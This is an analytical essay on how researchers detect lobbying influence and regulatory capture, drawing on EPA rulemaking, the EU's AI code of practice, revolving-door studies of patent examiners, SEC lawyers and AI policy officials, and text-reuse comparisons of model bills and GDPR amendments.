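A comparison of draft and final texts cannot detect influence over the draft. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, looked for such influence in 90 rules that the EPA issued between 1994 and 2009. Each rule limited toxic air pollution from one kind of industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. The EPA did not have to log the contacts it had with outsiders before publishing a draft, but it logged many of them for these rules. Law students sorted the entries by date, type and the outsider's affiliation.

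Before publishing each draft rule, the EPA had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, such as meetings, calls and letters, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. It exchanged another 86 written communications per rule with companies through formal requests for information. Most of the discussion took place before the public could comment, in a stage that lasted about four years on average, compared with a year and a half from draft to final rule.

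The comments were lopsided too, though less so. Industry sent 81 per cent of them, compared with 57 per cent in the Yackees' sample. Public interest groups sent 4 per cent and commented on fewer than half of the rules. The students read the EPA's summaries of the most significant comments and coded whether each resulting change weakened or strengthened the rule. Of these changes, 83 per cent weakened it.

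Most of that imbalance arose because most requests were for weaker rules. The EPA discussed about 22 significant issues per rule and made changes on 13 of them. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Those figures imply that each rule drew roughly 16 requests to weaken it and six to strengthen it. If the EPA had granted both kinds at the same rate, nearly three-quarters of its changes would still have weakened the rules. The remaining difference suggests that the EPA was somewhat more receptive to industry, but there is also a legal explanation. An American agency that adds a new duty after the comment period risks a lawsuit from companies that had no chance to comment on it, and removing a duty does not create that risk.

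The coding was also shaky. The EPA's summaries generally did not name commenters, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that every weakening change came from industry and every strengthening one from public interest groups. They could not reliably separate large changes from small ones. Agreement between coders on changes that favoured public interest groups scored only 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. Weakening changes became more frequent as industry sent more comments, but also as public interest groups sent more, probably because large and contested rules attract more comments from both sides and undergo more changes.

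The contacts before the draft are the more striking result, but they have several possible explanations. Officials needed to know how factories worked, and one told an interviewer that rules written from textbooks would be ridiculous. Companies were also answering questions the EPA had asked. In Remapping Debate's *Regulators don't listen to us*, Wagner called the contacts "very lopsided", but she and others thought it rash to conclude that business was making all the decisions. Public interest groups may have put in less effort, or agencies may have been trying to protect themselves from lawsuits by industry.

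Yackee and her co-authors found suggestive evidence that early participants influenced what went into draft rules and stopped some unwanted rules from being drafted. The research covered almost 500 comments on 36 transport rules. Each rule had begun with an advance notice, which invites comments before the agency writes a draft, so the earliest requests were on record. Comparing texts would miss the blocked rules because they were never drafted.

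Success rates from the comment period alone can be badly misleading. Suppose an industry wants 20 concessions and obtains 18 before the draft appears. During the comment period it asks for the other two and gets neither, while consumer groups ask for five small improvements and get three. The industry's success rate is 0 per cent and the consumer groups' is 60 per cent, so anyone who looked only at the comment period would conclude that the agency favoured consumers.

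Officials might also make a draft deliberately strict because they expect to make concessions. The final rule could then be about right even if 83 per cent of the changes weakened it. Wagner and colleagues doubt that the EPA did this. Courts consider each objection separately, so an agency gets no credit for having compromised overall, and it can't predict how many objections it will receive. They also point out that courts ruled on six of the 90 rules, and that environmental groups won five of those cases, sometimes because the EPA had protected the public less than the law required. Groups tend to sue where they expect to win, so the other 84 rules may have been better. But those five rules can be judged against what the statute required, as well as by the count of changes.

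Lobbying can continue after the comment period, when the White House reviews the more important rules before they become final. Yackee and Simon Haeder looked at rules that interest groups had lobbied on between 2005 and 2011, and compared their texts before and after this review. On average, 18 per cent of the content changed. A researcher who compares only the published draft with the final rule may credit those changes to the public comments.

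### Divided industries and inflated requests

The calculation treats an industry as one side, but companies often want different things. A developer that sells access to its models may want fewer requirements to disclose how they work, while a company that builds a medical product on one of those models wants more. Publishers want stricter copyright rules than AI developers do. If a researcher labels all of them "business", their requests partly cancel out, and a rule that suits three large developers may appear to treat business evenly. It works better to group commenters by what they stand to gain than by sector.

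Even separating organisations from individuals can be hard. Fan and Yao had to infer which commenters were organisations from the titles of comments, because the public data left out organisations' names. One method classed 28.6 per cent of commenters as organisations, and a stricter one classed 14.4 per cent.

Success rates can also mislead because requests differ in size and sincerity. Stuart Shapiro found in *When Will They Listen?* that agencies made changes more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer language, and significantly less often when it asked for a change of policy. A trade body that requests 20 clarifications and one large exemption could therefore have a high success rate without getting anything it valued. A company that asks for ten concessions because it needs two, and gets those two, has a success rate of only 20 per cent even though it got everything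 it wanted. Yackee's coders reduced this problem by looking at the main changes each commenter requested.

An agency may also grant a request because it had already come to the same view. Some requests have no opponents, such as a request to correct an obvious technical error in a draft. In the earlier example, suppose that nobody opposed 20 of the 60 requests for weaker rules, and that the agency granted all 20. It granted 11 of the other 40, or 27.5 per cent, which is close to the 22.5 per cent for stronger rules. If all the requests for stronger rules were opposed, most of the original gap came from unopposed requests.

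### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. A voluntary code of practice spells out how they can comply. The code suits this method because its drafters published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final version in July 2025.

According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), independent experts appointed by its AI Office to lead four working groups wrote the first draft, drawing on a consultation with many kinds of participants. Euronews (2025) reported that there were thirteen experts and about 1,000 participants. Participants could attend plenary sessions and comment on each draft. Companies that provide general-purpose models also had separate workshops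 with the experts.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, used interviews and lobby papers to investigate the drafting of the EU AI Code. They concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that the campaigners said had privileged access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach".

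The Commission had announced the workshops in July 2024, before the drafting began. It explained that the code was mainly for providers, and promised to share the minutes with all participants. The Act likewise allows the AI Office to invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". Access was unequal, as the campaigners said, but the Act itself gives these groups unequal roles. Critics who call the workshops a departure from the statute would have to show that the Commission went further than the Act allowed.

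Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* makes an accusation closer to one-directional responsiveness. It alleged in June 2025, shortly before drafting ended, that the Commission had given privileged access to a few leading American companies. Such late access is more suspicious than an announced workshop because other participants have no later draft to respond to.

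Campaigners also complained about the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the two groups were taking an alleged conflict of interest to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said the Commission had not responded when they raised the issue. A consultant with clients in the industry may have had an opportunity to favour them, but judging this would require knowing which parts of the text the consultants worked on.

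The clearest weakening between drafts was on discrimination. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, the serious, wide-reaching risks that providers of the most capable models would have to address. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks that providers could consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this narrowed the law. Birhane and colleagues write that the code "was diluted at each stage until protections for human rights were made optional".

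That description fits the third draft better than the final code. Under the final version, these providers had to consider risks to fundamental rights when identifying the risks their models pose. But the only risks all of them had to assess were four named ones: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Discrimination was still not among them, so the last round restored only some of what the third draft had removed.

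The drafters gave a milder account of the third draft. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes "a more streamlined structure with refined commitments and measures". Streamlining can make a text clearer, weaker or both. The shorter list of risks would have saved developers work, but a drafter who feared catastrophic accidents might also have preferred it because it would focus companies on the gravest dangers. The American government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Euronews reported this at the end of April, so the letter more plausibly influenced the final version than the third draft.

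Developers did not get everything they wanted. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, notes that the final code contains five measures on copyright, including a commitment to respect website owners' rights reservations when collecting data. The code also kept a requirement, with exceptions, that outsiders evaluate the most capable models. Companies pressed the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act, and IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that the Commission refused at the time. But the EU postponed some of the Act's other duties in 2026, so a researcher who stopped collecting evidence in July 2025 would have counted the request for delay as a complete failure.

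The companies also disagreed about the resulting code. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reported that Meta, Google and OpenAI were still undecided a day after publication. Google and OpenAI later signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta's refusal is some evidence that it did not control the drafting, but a company may also refuse in the hope of better terms later.

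Outsiders cannot yet calculate success rates for requests to change the code, because many of the requests are not public. They can count the provisions that became weaker, but not the requests that each side made or that the drafters rejected. The workshop minutes and the written comments on each draft would supply most of the missing information.

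## Revolving doors between AI companies and government

A gap in success rates may show that officials favour a company's requests, but it doesn't explain why. Some officials may have worked for the company or may want to. The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts affect. It's one of the easiest signs of capture to observe, because people announce their new jobs and companies publicise their hires. But the same career can have several quite different explanations.

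### What each explanation predicts

Officials might go easy on a company because they want a job there or have former colleagues there. A company may hire a former official mainly for their contacts. But officials may instead enforce the rules strictly to show future employers their skill. People may also move between government and industry simply because both need the same rare expertise.

| Explanation | What one should find if it is true |
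|---|---|
| Favours for a future employer | Leniency toward likely employers, mostly when they are hiring |
| Loyalty to a past employer | Leniency toward the old employer from the official's first day |
| Sale of contacts | A former official earns less once their contacts leave office |
| Strict enforcement to display skill | Officials who later join the industry are tougher than those who stay |
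| Need for expertise | People move because of what they know, and treat all companies alike |

Officials can favour a future employer without making a deal with it. Unlike bribes, which have to stay secret, a company's hiring is visible to everyone. If the officials who got good jobs there were the ones who accommodated the company, their successors can infer that doing the same may get them hired too.

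### Broadcasters, senators and patents

In 1979 William Gormley tested the loyalty explanation on the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, he found that decisions favourable to broadcasters became more likely when people moved from the industry to the Commission. In 1986 Cohen extended the analysis to cover how commissioners left as well as how they arrived, but found that an industry background did not help to explain their votes. The Commission had seven members in those years, so a few individuals could have changed either result. Presidents who wanted a lenient Commission may also have picked broadcasters for their existing lenient views.

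*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of lobbyists' contacts from the value of their knowledge by examining what happened to the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator when that senator left office. These lobbyists lost a connection but kept their knowledge of policy. Their revenue fell by 24 per cent on average, immediately and for the long term, and it fell further if the senator was more senior. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes an earlier version of the research, in which revenue also fell when senators left unexpectedly, which makes it unlikely that clients were already leaving.

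So clients pay for contacts, but most of the revenue remained after the loss of the senator. That remaining revenue presumably paid for expertise and other contacts. The study measures what clients were willing to pay, not whether any law changed as a result.

The best evidence that officials do favours for future employers comes from patents. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies about a million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office between 2001 and 2015. An examiner decides whether to grant each patent, and a busy supervisor usually approves the decision with little checking. Many examiners leave after a few years for better-paid work at the law firms that file applications. The office's letters name both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is. Within each specialised unit, the office assigns applications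 more or less at random, so examiners cannot pick out easy ones from a firm they like.

In simplified form, Tabakovic and Wollmann estimated

$$G_{ij} = a_i + b_j + \beta H_{ij} + \text{other factors}$$

where $G_{ij}$ is 1 if examiner $i$ granted an application from firm $j$ and 0 if the firm gave up on it, and $H_{ij}$ is 1 if that firm later hired that examiner. The term $a_i$ captures how lenient the examiner is with everybody, and $b_j$ how well the firm does with every examiner. What remains, $\beta$, is the examiner's extra leniency toward a future employer. It came to about 8.5 percentage points, compared with an overall grant rate of 63 per cent.

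Three further results make it less likely that examiners grant a firm's applications and later join it simply because the firm does good work. First, examiners who later left were also more lenient, by about 5 points, toward other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, which might have hired them but did not. Second, the extra leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring, and law firms took on about three times as many examiners in 2005 as in 2009. Third, examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. The examiners had chosen their universities long before they saw any applications.

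The leniency also seems to have lowered the quality of patents. Those that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents.

This is some of the clearest evidence on revolving doors, but Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that it does not imply any explicit agreement. The law firms may only have recruited people who knew the system. If so, the study shows a departure from the public interest and a motive for it, but not the intent and action by the industry that Carpenter and Moss require for a finding of capture. Tabakovic and Wollmann also don't think their results alone justify banning such moves, since the prospect of a good job later may attract talented examiners and make them work harder.

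### Lawyers who got tougher

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, found nearly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end, 196 of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 37 had left for other employers and the remaining 31 per cent had joined private law firms, many of which defend companies against the SEC. The researchers judged toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyers referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the chief executive personally.

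In cases that involved damages, lawyers who later joined private firms won higher damages, but they did not differ in how often criminal proceedings followed or the chief executive was charged. The pattern was stronger among those who joined firms that specialised in SEC cases. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than one in the middle of the range, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8 per cent more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4 per cent more likely. If the best lawyers were simply both tougher and more employable, one would expect good lawyers who left for other firms to have been just as tough, but deHaan and colleagues did not find this.

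However, the study also found that, on some measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when the firms they joined had many former SEC staff. In a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were no softer or tougher than the rest, which counts against the loyalty explanation.

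The bigger gap is cases that never reached court. The SEC does not release data on people it investigated but did not charge, so the study would miss a lawyer who quietly dropped a case. Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement, cited academic research on SEC lawyers' careers to defend the revolving door around the time he joined a large law firm. POGO replied in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that subtle effects may not show up in such statistics. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

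The patent and SEC studies are broadly compatible. deHaan and colleagues mostly measured how tough SEC lawyers were in general, while Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how patent examiners treated one firm compared with others. An official could be strict with nearly everyone and still go easy on a future employer. Toughness is also more visible in a lawyer's work, because a courtroom victory over a large company advertises the lawyer's skill, while hardly anyone hears about a patent that an examiner refused. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise reports that researchers' views of the revolving door depend on which agency they studied.

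### Investors in the White House

The most controversial recent case in AI policy is David Sacks, who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while keeping his role at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He was a special government employee, a status for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. Senator Warren's office (2025) notes that such employees face looser ethics rules than regular federal staff and that private companies may pay them for time they spend on government work.

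American law generally bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, but the government can waive the ban if it judges the interest too small to affect their integrity. According to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Sacks received such a waiver in March 2025 for his cryptocurrency investments. Connie Loizos's article *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* reports that he received another in June for his AI holdings. The March waiver, quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar*, covers matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". This allowed him to work on rules for the whole industry, but the quoted words would not cover, say, an investigation of a single company.

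*U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. He also sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis. Sacks has denied having a conflict of interest. The count of 400 probably overstates his stake, since by 2025 almost any software start-up had some tie to AI.

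An adviser who keeps his investments gains as soon as their value rises, without having to hope for a job later. The waivers are good evidence of this motive, but they don't show that it changed any decision. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that Sacks was still warning against overregulation after leaving the post, arguing that America was only six to nine months ahead of China. We would expect the same warning from someone who had believed it all along and from an investor who still owned the shares. A better test would be whether policies he worked on helped Craft's companies more than similar companies in which it had no stake.

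The connection may have been valuable even if Sacks did nothing to help anyone. When the AI start-up Vultron announced that it had raised $22 million, it described Craft Ventures as the firm co-founded by the White House AI adviser.

Others in the White House also came from the industry. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, served in the first Trump administration and then became a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on the executive branch, lists such people in its "AI Villains Tracker". But presidents appoint people who agree with them, and Trump had promised lighter regulation before he appointed any of these men, so their appointments may be a result of the policy rather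 than its cause.

Appointments like these also make lobbying figures harder to interpret. In *Bureaucratic Revolving Doors and Interest Group Participation in Policymaking*, Lee and You studied officials at the office that negotiates American trade deals and the firms connected to them. They argue that a firm makes less effort to influence policy once someone connected to it enters government, because that person already understands what the firm needs. A company with several former staff in an AI office might therefore report little lobbying and still have a lot of influence.

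The American government has organised some of these moves itself. In December 2025 it launched the US Tech Force, which is hiring 1,000 engineers and other specialists for government work. Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Palantir among the partner companies, which can nominate their own employees and have committed to considering members for jobs after two years. Members therefore know several likely future employers from the start, although an engineer who repairs a government database can do little to favour them.

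### A hundred former Biden officials

The Revolving Door Project also made the most systematic count of moves in the other direction. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden administration officials who had gone to work in the AI industry by 3 August. Its newsletter *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the number at more than 100 by 12 August. OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine.

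The group looked for former executive-branch officials at AI companies and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. It defined the industry broadly, including chip makers, consultancies, lobby groups and investment firms. Since it searched only for people who had joined the industry, the count does not show what share of senior officials did so. A president has about 4,000 political posts to fill, so 100 people would be a small fraction even if all had been political appointees. The count also leaves out Republicans and anyone who moved from a company into government. Biden's political appointees all needed new jobs in January 2025, when the AI industry was growing fast.

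Many of the named officials had little to do with regulating AI. OpenAI hired Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker, both formerly of the Defense Department, for its national security work. It also hired two people from the office that subsidised chip factories. Anthropic's hires included Tarun Chhabra, formerly of the National Security Council. Their experience is useful to companies that want to sell software to the armed forces or build data centers.

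It is less obvious that these officials were hired to sell their contacts, because most of their colleagues had lost their jobs too. If the findings about lobbyists apply, a former Biden official was worth less as a contact after Trump took office. The Revolving Door Project suggests that the companies expect the hires to be useful under the next Democratic administration. In the meantime, the hires may have reduced Anthropic's influence somewhat. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that they annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI, and that the company later came close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job.

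In February 2026 Anthropic added Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*, 2026). Liddell had also been an executive at Microsoft and General Motors, so Anthropic may have chosen him for reasons other than his contacts. But if a company keeps hiring people with ties to whichever party has just taken power, contacts become the more likely explanation, because the value of technical knowledge doesn't depend on who is in office. A month earlier, OpenAI had made Ann O'Leary its head of global policy. She had been chief of staff to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026) notes that she had since spent more than four years at a law firm.

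### Testing institutes and Mistral

Ever since governments set up institutes to test the leading developers' models, staff have moved between the institutes and the developers. Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI on making models do what people intend, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving went from Google DeepMind to the British institute, and Jade Leung went there from OpenAI before becoming the prime minister's adviser on AI. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, also joined Anthropic that year as a part-time adviser and said he would give his pay to charity.

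In August 2024 Kelly's institute announced agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day and on similar terms. Anthropic later hired her, but this decision shows no sign that she favoured it over OpenAI. This is very weak evidence, because it is a single decision and both companies were plausible future employers at the time.

For people who test models, showing skill may do more to win a job at an AI company than granting favours, because a developer has a strong reason to hire someone who finds a serious flaw in its model. People who decide which models to test, or whether to publish the results, have more opportunity to grant favours, like an SEC lawyer who can quietly drop a case.

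The best-known European example is Cédric O, the French secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. Birhane and colleagues cite him because he became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, France's leading developer of AI models. The more plausible suspicion is that Mistral benefited from his contacts, since it was founded in 2023, too late for him to have done it favours while in office. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, which suited Mistral. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told critics at the time that the law should regulate products that use AI, not the models underneath them.

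O had publicly opposed the draft Act in June 2023 by signing an open letter from European executives. The French government also had its own reason to protect the country's most promising AI company. To show that O influenced the government's position, one would need to know whom he contacted and whether that position changed afterwards.

The news articles that Birhane and colleagues analysed included ten revolving-door cases, of which six were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, a public official owned a stake in a company while in office.

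### Few experts, many moves

Moves between government and AI companies are weak evidence of capture, mainly because so few people can do the work. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gives a rough estimate that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a regulator that would approve advanced models before release, argues that an agency without technical expertise could hardly check developers' experiments reliably. A government that refused to hire from the industry would have to accept many of the developers' claims without checking them.

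A competent, independent AI institute would hire former company staff and lose some of its own staff to companies, as a captured one would. If 95 per cent of captured institutes and 90 per cent of independent ones had such links, the links would be very weak evidence of capture, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. A move into a job that needs no rare technical skill is somewhat stronger evidence. A company that hires a former minister as a lobbyist is more likely to be hiring for contacts than one that hires a former tester to do research.

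Officials' decisions are much better evidence of capture than their career moves. Suppose an official grants half of the exemption requests from each of two companies, A and B. Company A then begins to discuss a job with the official, who from that point grants 80 per cent of A's requests and 55 per cent of B's. The small rise for B may reflect a general change, such as a new policy, but A's approval rate rose by 25 percentage points more than B's, and that difference would be hard to explain by a shortage of experts.

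A researcher would need many decisions to be sure. If A made only ten requests after the talks began, an official who gave it the same 55 per cent chance as B would still grant eight or more of them about one time in ten. Tabakovic and Wollmann had a million patent applications, while an AI institute may publish a handful of evaluations a year, most of them by teams. A researcher might be able to pool decisions from several institutes, or use smaller decisions, such as how long to give each developer to fix a flaw before the institute publishes it.

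Some job talks leave a dated record, because senior American officials must notify their ethics office within three working days of starting to negotiate for a private job. They must also stop working on matters that affect the possible employer. This protects the public, but it leaves researchers with no decisions to examine after the talks begin. Any favours would have to come before the talks, while the official was only hoping for an offer.

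The patent study dealt with this by looking at firms that might have hired an examiner but did not. That is harder in AI, because a tester may hope for an offer from any of three or four leading developers and go easy on all of them. Comparing the developer that eventually hired the tester with the others would then show no difference. It would be better to compare testers who later joined the industry with testers who stayed in government, to see whether the two groups treated the leading developers differently and whether the difference grew when those developers were hiring.

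## Who drafted the text

Drafting provenance is the record of who first wrote the words of a rule, law or plan. It can show which words a company wrote, whereas an official's career can only suggest a reason for favouring the company. Some of this record is public, because legislatures publish bills and amendments, and lobbyists sometimes publish the wording they want. If a law shares a long and unusual sentence with a lobbyist's earlier paper, that is probably not a coincidence. But the match does not show why officials used the sentence, or whether the public was worse off as a result.

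### Measuring copied wording

To measure copying, a researcher splits both texts into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. The first sequence covers words 1 to 5, the second covers words 2 to 6, and so on, so a 24-word passage contains 24 − 5 + 1 = 20 sequences. The researcher then counts how many of them also appear in the lobbyist's draft. The resulting share is called containment:

$$\text{containment} = \frac{\text{shared sequences}}{\text{all sequences in the official passage}}$$

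If 14 of the 20 sequences appear in the lobbyist's earlier draft, containment is 14/20, or 0.7.

A score of 0.7 can mean that officials copied almost everything. In a 24-word passage, most words belong to five different five-word sequences, so changing two neighbouring words in the middle breaks six of the 20 sequences. The passage would then score 0.7 even though 22 of its words came from the lobbyist.

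The formula divides by the length of the official passage because the question is where that passage came from. Dividing by the length of the lobbyist's draft would show how much of the draft officials used, which can be misleading because a company might send officials 5,000 words and care about only one 24-word exemption.

The researcher also has to remove boilerplate, the stock phrases that many unrelated laws share, such as "for the purposes of this section". If six of the 14 shared sequences were boilerplate, removing them from both the numerator and the denominator would leave 8 out of 14, or 0.57. The researcher has to check dates too. Lobbyists often quote the official draft they want to change, so a match may only show that the lobbyist copied the officials.

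### Model bills in American states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings state legislators, most of them Republicans, together with companies to write model bills, which legislators can introduce in their own states with little extra work. ALEC reported about 2,000 legislators as members, roughly a third of the national total, when Hertel-Fernandez (2014) studied it in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*. Legislators paid $50 a year, while companies paid $7,000 to $25,000.

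Hertel-Fernandez had an internal ALEC scorecard from 1995 that listed 231 laws based on the group's models, so he did not have to search for copied text. ALEC may have wanted to exaggerate its success, but he checked ten states and matched nearly all of the listed models to actual legislation.

He expected legislators to rely on ALEC when they had little time or staff, and the data fitted this. In those ten states, he estimated that for legislators with no committee leadership posts, about 17 per cent of the bills they introduced or sponsored came from ALEC. The figure was 7 per cent for those with three or more such posts, who usually have more staff. The gap was much wider among the most conservative legislators (35 per cent against 10), and he found no clear gap among the most liberal.

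Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that these correlations can't show whether the same legislators would have passed similar laws without ALEC's help. Legislatures with few staff also copy more from other states' laws, so a shortage of time seems to encourage copying regardless of who wrote the original.

Later research has compared the texts themselves. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compares nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. In 2019 *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity published "Copy, Paste, Legislate", which compared more than 2,100 model texts with nearly a million bills. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *About this report*, the software reduced words to their roots and looked for shared strings of six or more words. It then scored each pair of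 texts from 0 to 100, based on the longest shared string and the number of shared strings. The reporters counted only scores of 80 or above.

The reporters found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills, about 1 per cent of all the bills they searched. More than 2,100 became law. The true number is certainly higher, since many groups keep their model bills private and the reporters estimated that another 10,000 bills below the cutoff were probably copies. But the count is a poor measure of capture because the bills had varied aims. More than 4,000 benefited industry, while others proposed taxes on sugary drinks, made voting easier for members of the military or required sex offenders to register.

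Sponsorship is also a weak sign that a legislator serves whoever wrote the bill. The legislator with the most copied bills, Thomas Murt of Pennsylvania, had sponsored or co-sponsored 72, from both conservative and liberal groups. He was the main sponsor of only one, a ban on smoking in workplaces. The others came to him as short memos asking for co-sponsors, without the bill's text or its author's name.

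The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors, and 20 either did not know where their bill came from or said they had written at least part of it. In Colorado, State Senator Jerry Sonnenberg introduced the Asbestos Transparency Act, arguing that transparency helps consumers. The bill, an ALEC model, would have made people with an asbestos-related cancer seek money from a compensation trust before they could sue a company. Sonnenberg relied on an expert witness to explain the bill, and later said he had not known that the witness worked for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. Colorado rejected the bill twice, but 12 other states passed versions of it.

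### Copied amendments in Brussels

In January 2012 the European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data. Activists then set up LobbyPlag, a website that compared leaked lobby papers with amendments from members of the European Parliament (MEPs). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013) reports that 19 MEPs had proposed amendments copied from industry.

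The best-known was Malcolm Harbour, a British Conservative. *Data Protection Regulation*, a briefing by the privacy campaigners Open Rights Group, puts the share of his amendments containing lobbyists' wording at 25.45 per cent. He had 14 such amendments, which implies a total of only 55, so the percentage is less precise than it looks. One of the 14, which matched a text from Amazon and eBay word for word, removed or weakened a clause under which consent would not count if the company had far more power than the person giving it.

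Harbour's opponents copied too. In *The Politics of Datafication*, Hildén (2019) found that MEPs on the right mostly copied from companies, while those on the left copied from civil rights groups. Green and Pirate MEPs copied extensively from Bits of Freedom and European Digital Rights. Eva Lichtenberger, a Green MEP, told The Independent that the two sides were still not balanced, because industry sent hundreds of submissions and campaign groups sent far fewer. Her point is fair, but it is about who has the resources to write amendments, and counting copied amendments does not measure that.

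LobbyPlag also rated more than 3,100 amendments by their effect on privacy. It judged 1,263 weaker than the Commission's proposal, 943 stronger and 953 neutral. Privacy activists ran the site, so others might have rated some amendments differently.

Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, called it rather simplistic to judge the lobbying by the scale of copied amendments. One reason is that an amendment is only a proposal. Hildén used plagiarism software to compare the changes Parliament eventually adopted with the leaked lobby papers, and found a 12 per cent match with the paper from the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU. But when he read the two documents, only one passage looked copied. Many of the other matches were phrases that both documents had taken from the Commission's proposal.

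Parliament had changed course partly because Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting. Privacy-minded MEPs used the scandal to win support for stricter rules. But the final law was closer to the version negotiated by member states' ministers in the Council. In the University of Helsinki's *EU data protection policy heavily impacted by forceful lobbying*, Hildén says many of the Council's amendments look as if they came straight from technology lobbyists' proposals. The public knows little about whom the ministers met. LobbyPlag had therefore found the most copying in Parliament, where it was easiest to look, and most of what it found there never became law.

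### Help for legislators who already agree

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers a less sinister explanation for copied text. It argues that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already share their aims, by giving them information, political intelligence and labour, rather than buying votes or changing minds. This help is a subsidy because it lets legislators do more of what they were already doing. A model bill is one such subsidy. A conservative legislator with one part-time assistant may have wanted to limit lawsuits for years and lacked only a draft.

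Some of the European amendments fit this explanation. The Open Rights Group notes that a few MEPs wanted to abolish the requirement for companies to appoint a data protection officer, which went further than the European Banking Federation had recommended. Those MEPs presumably had views of their own.

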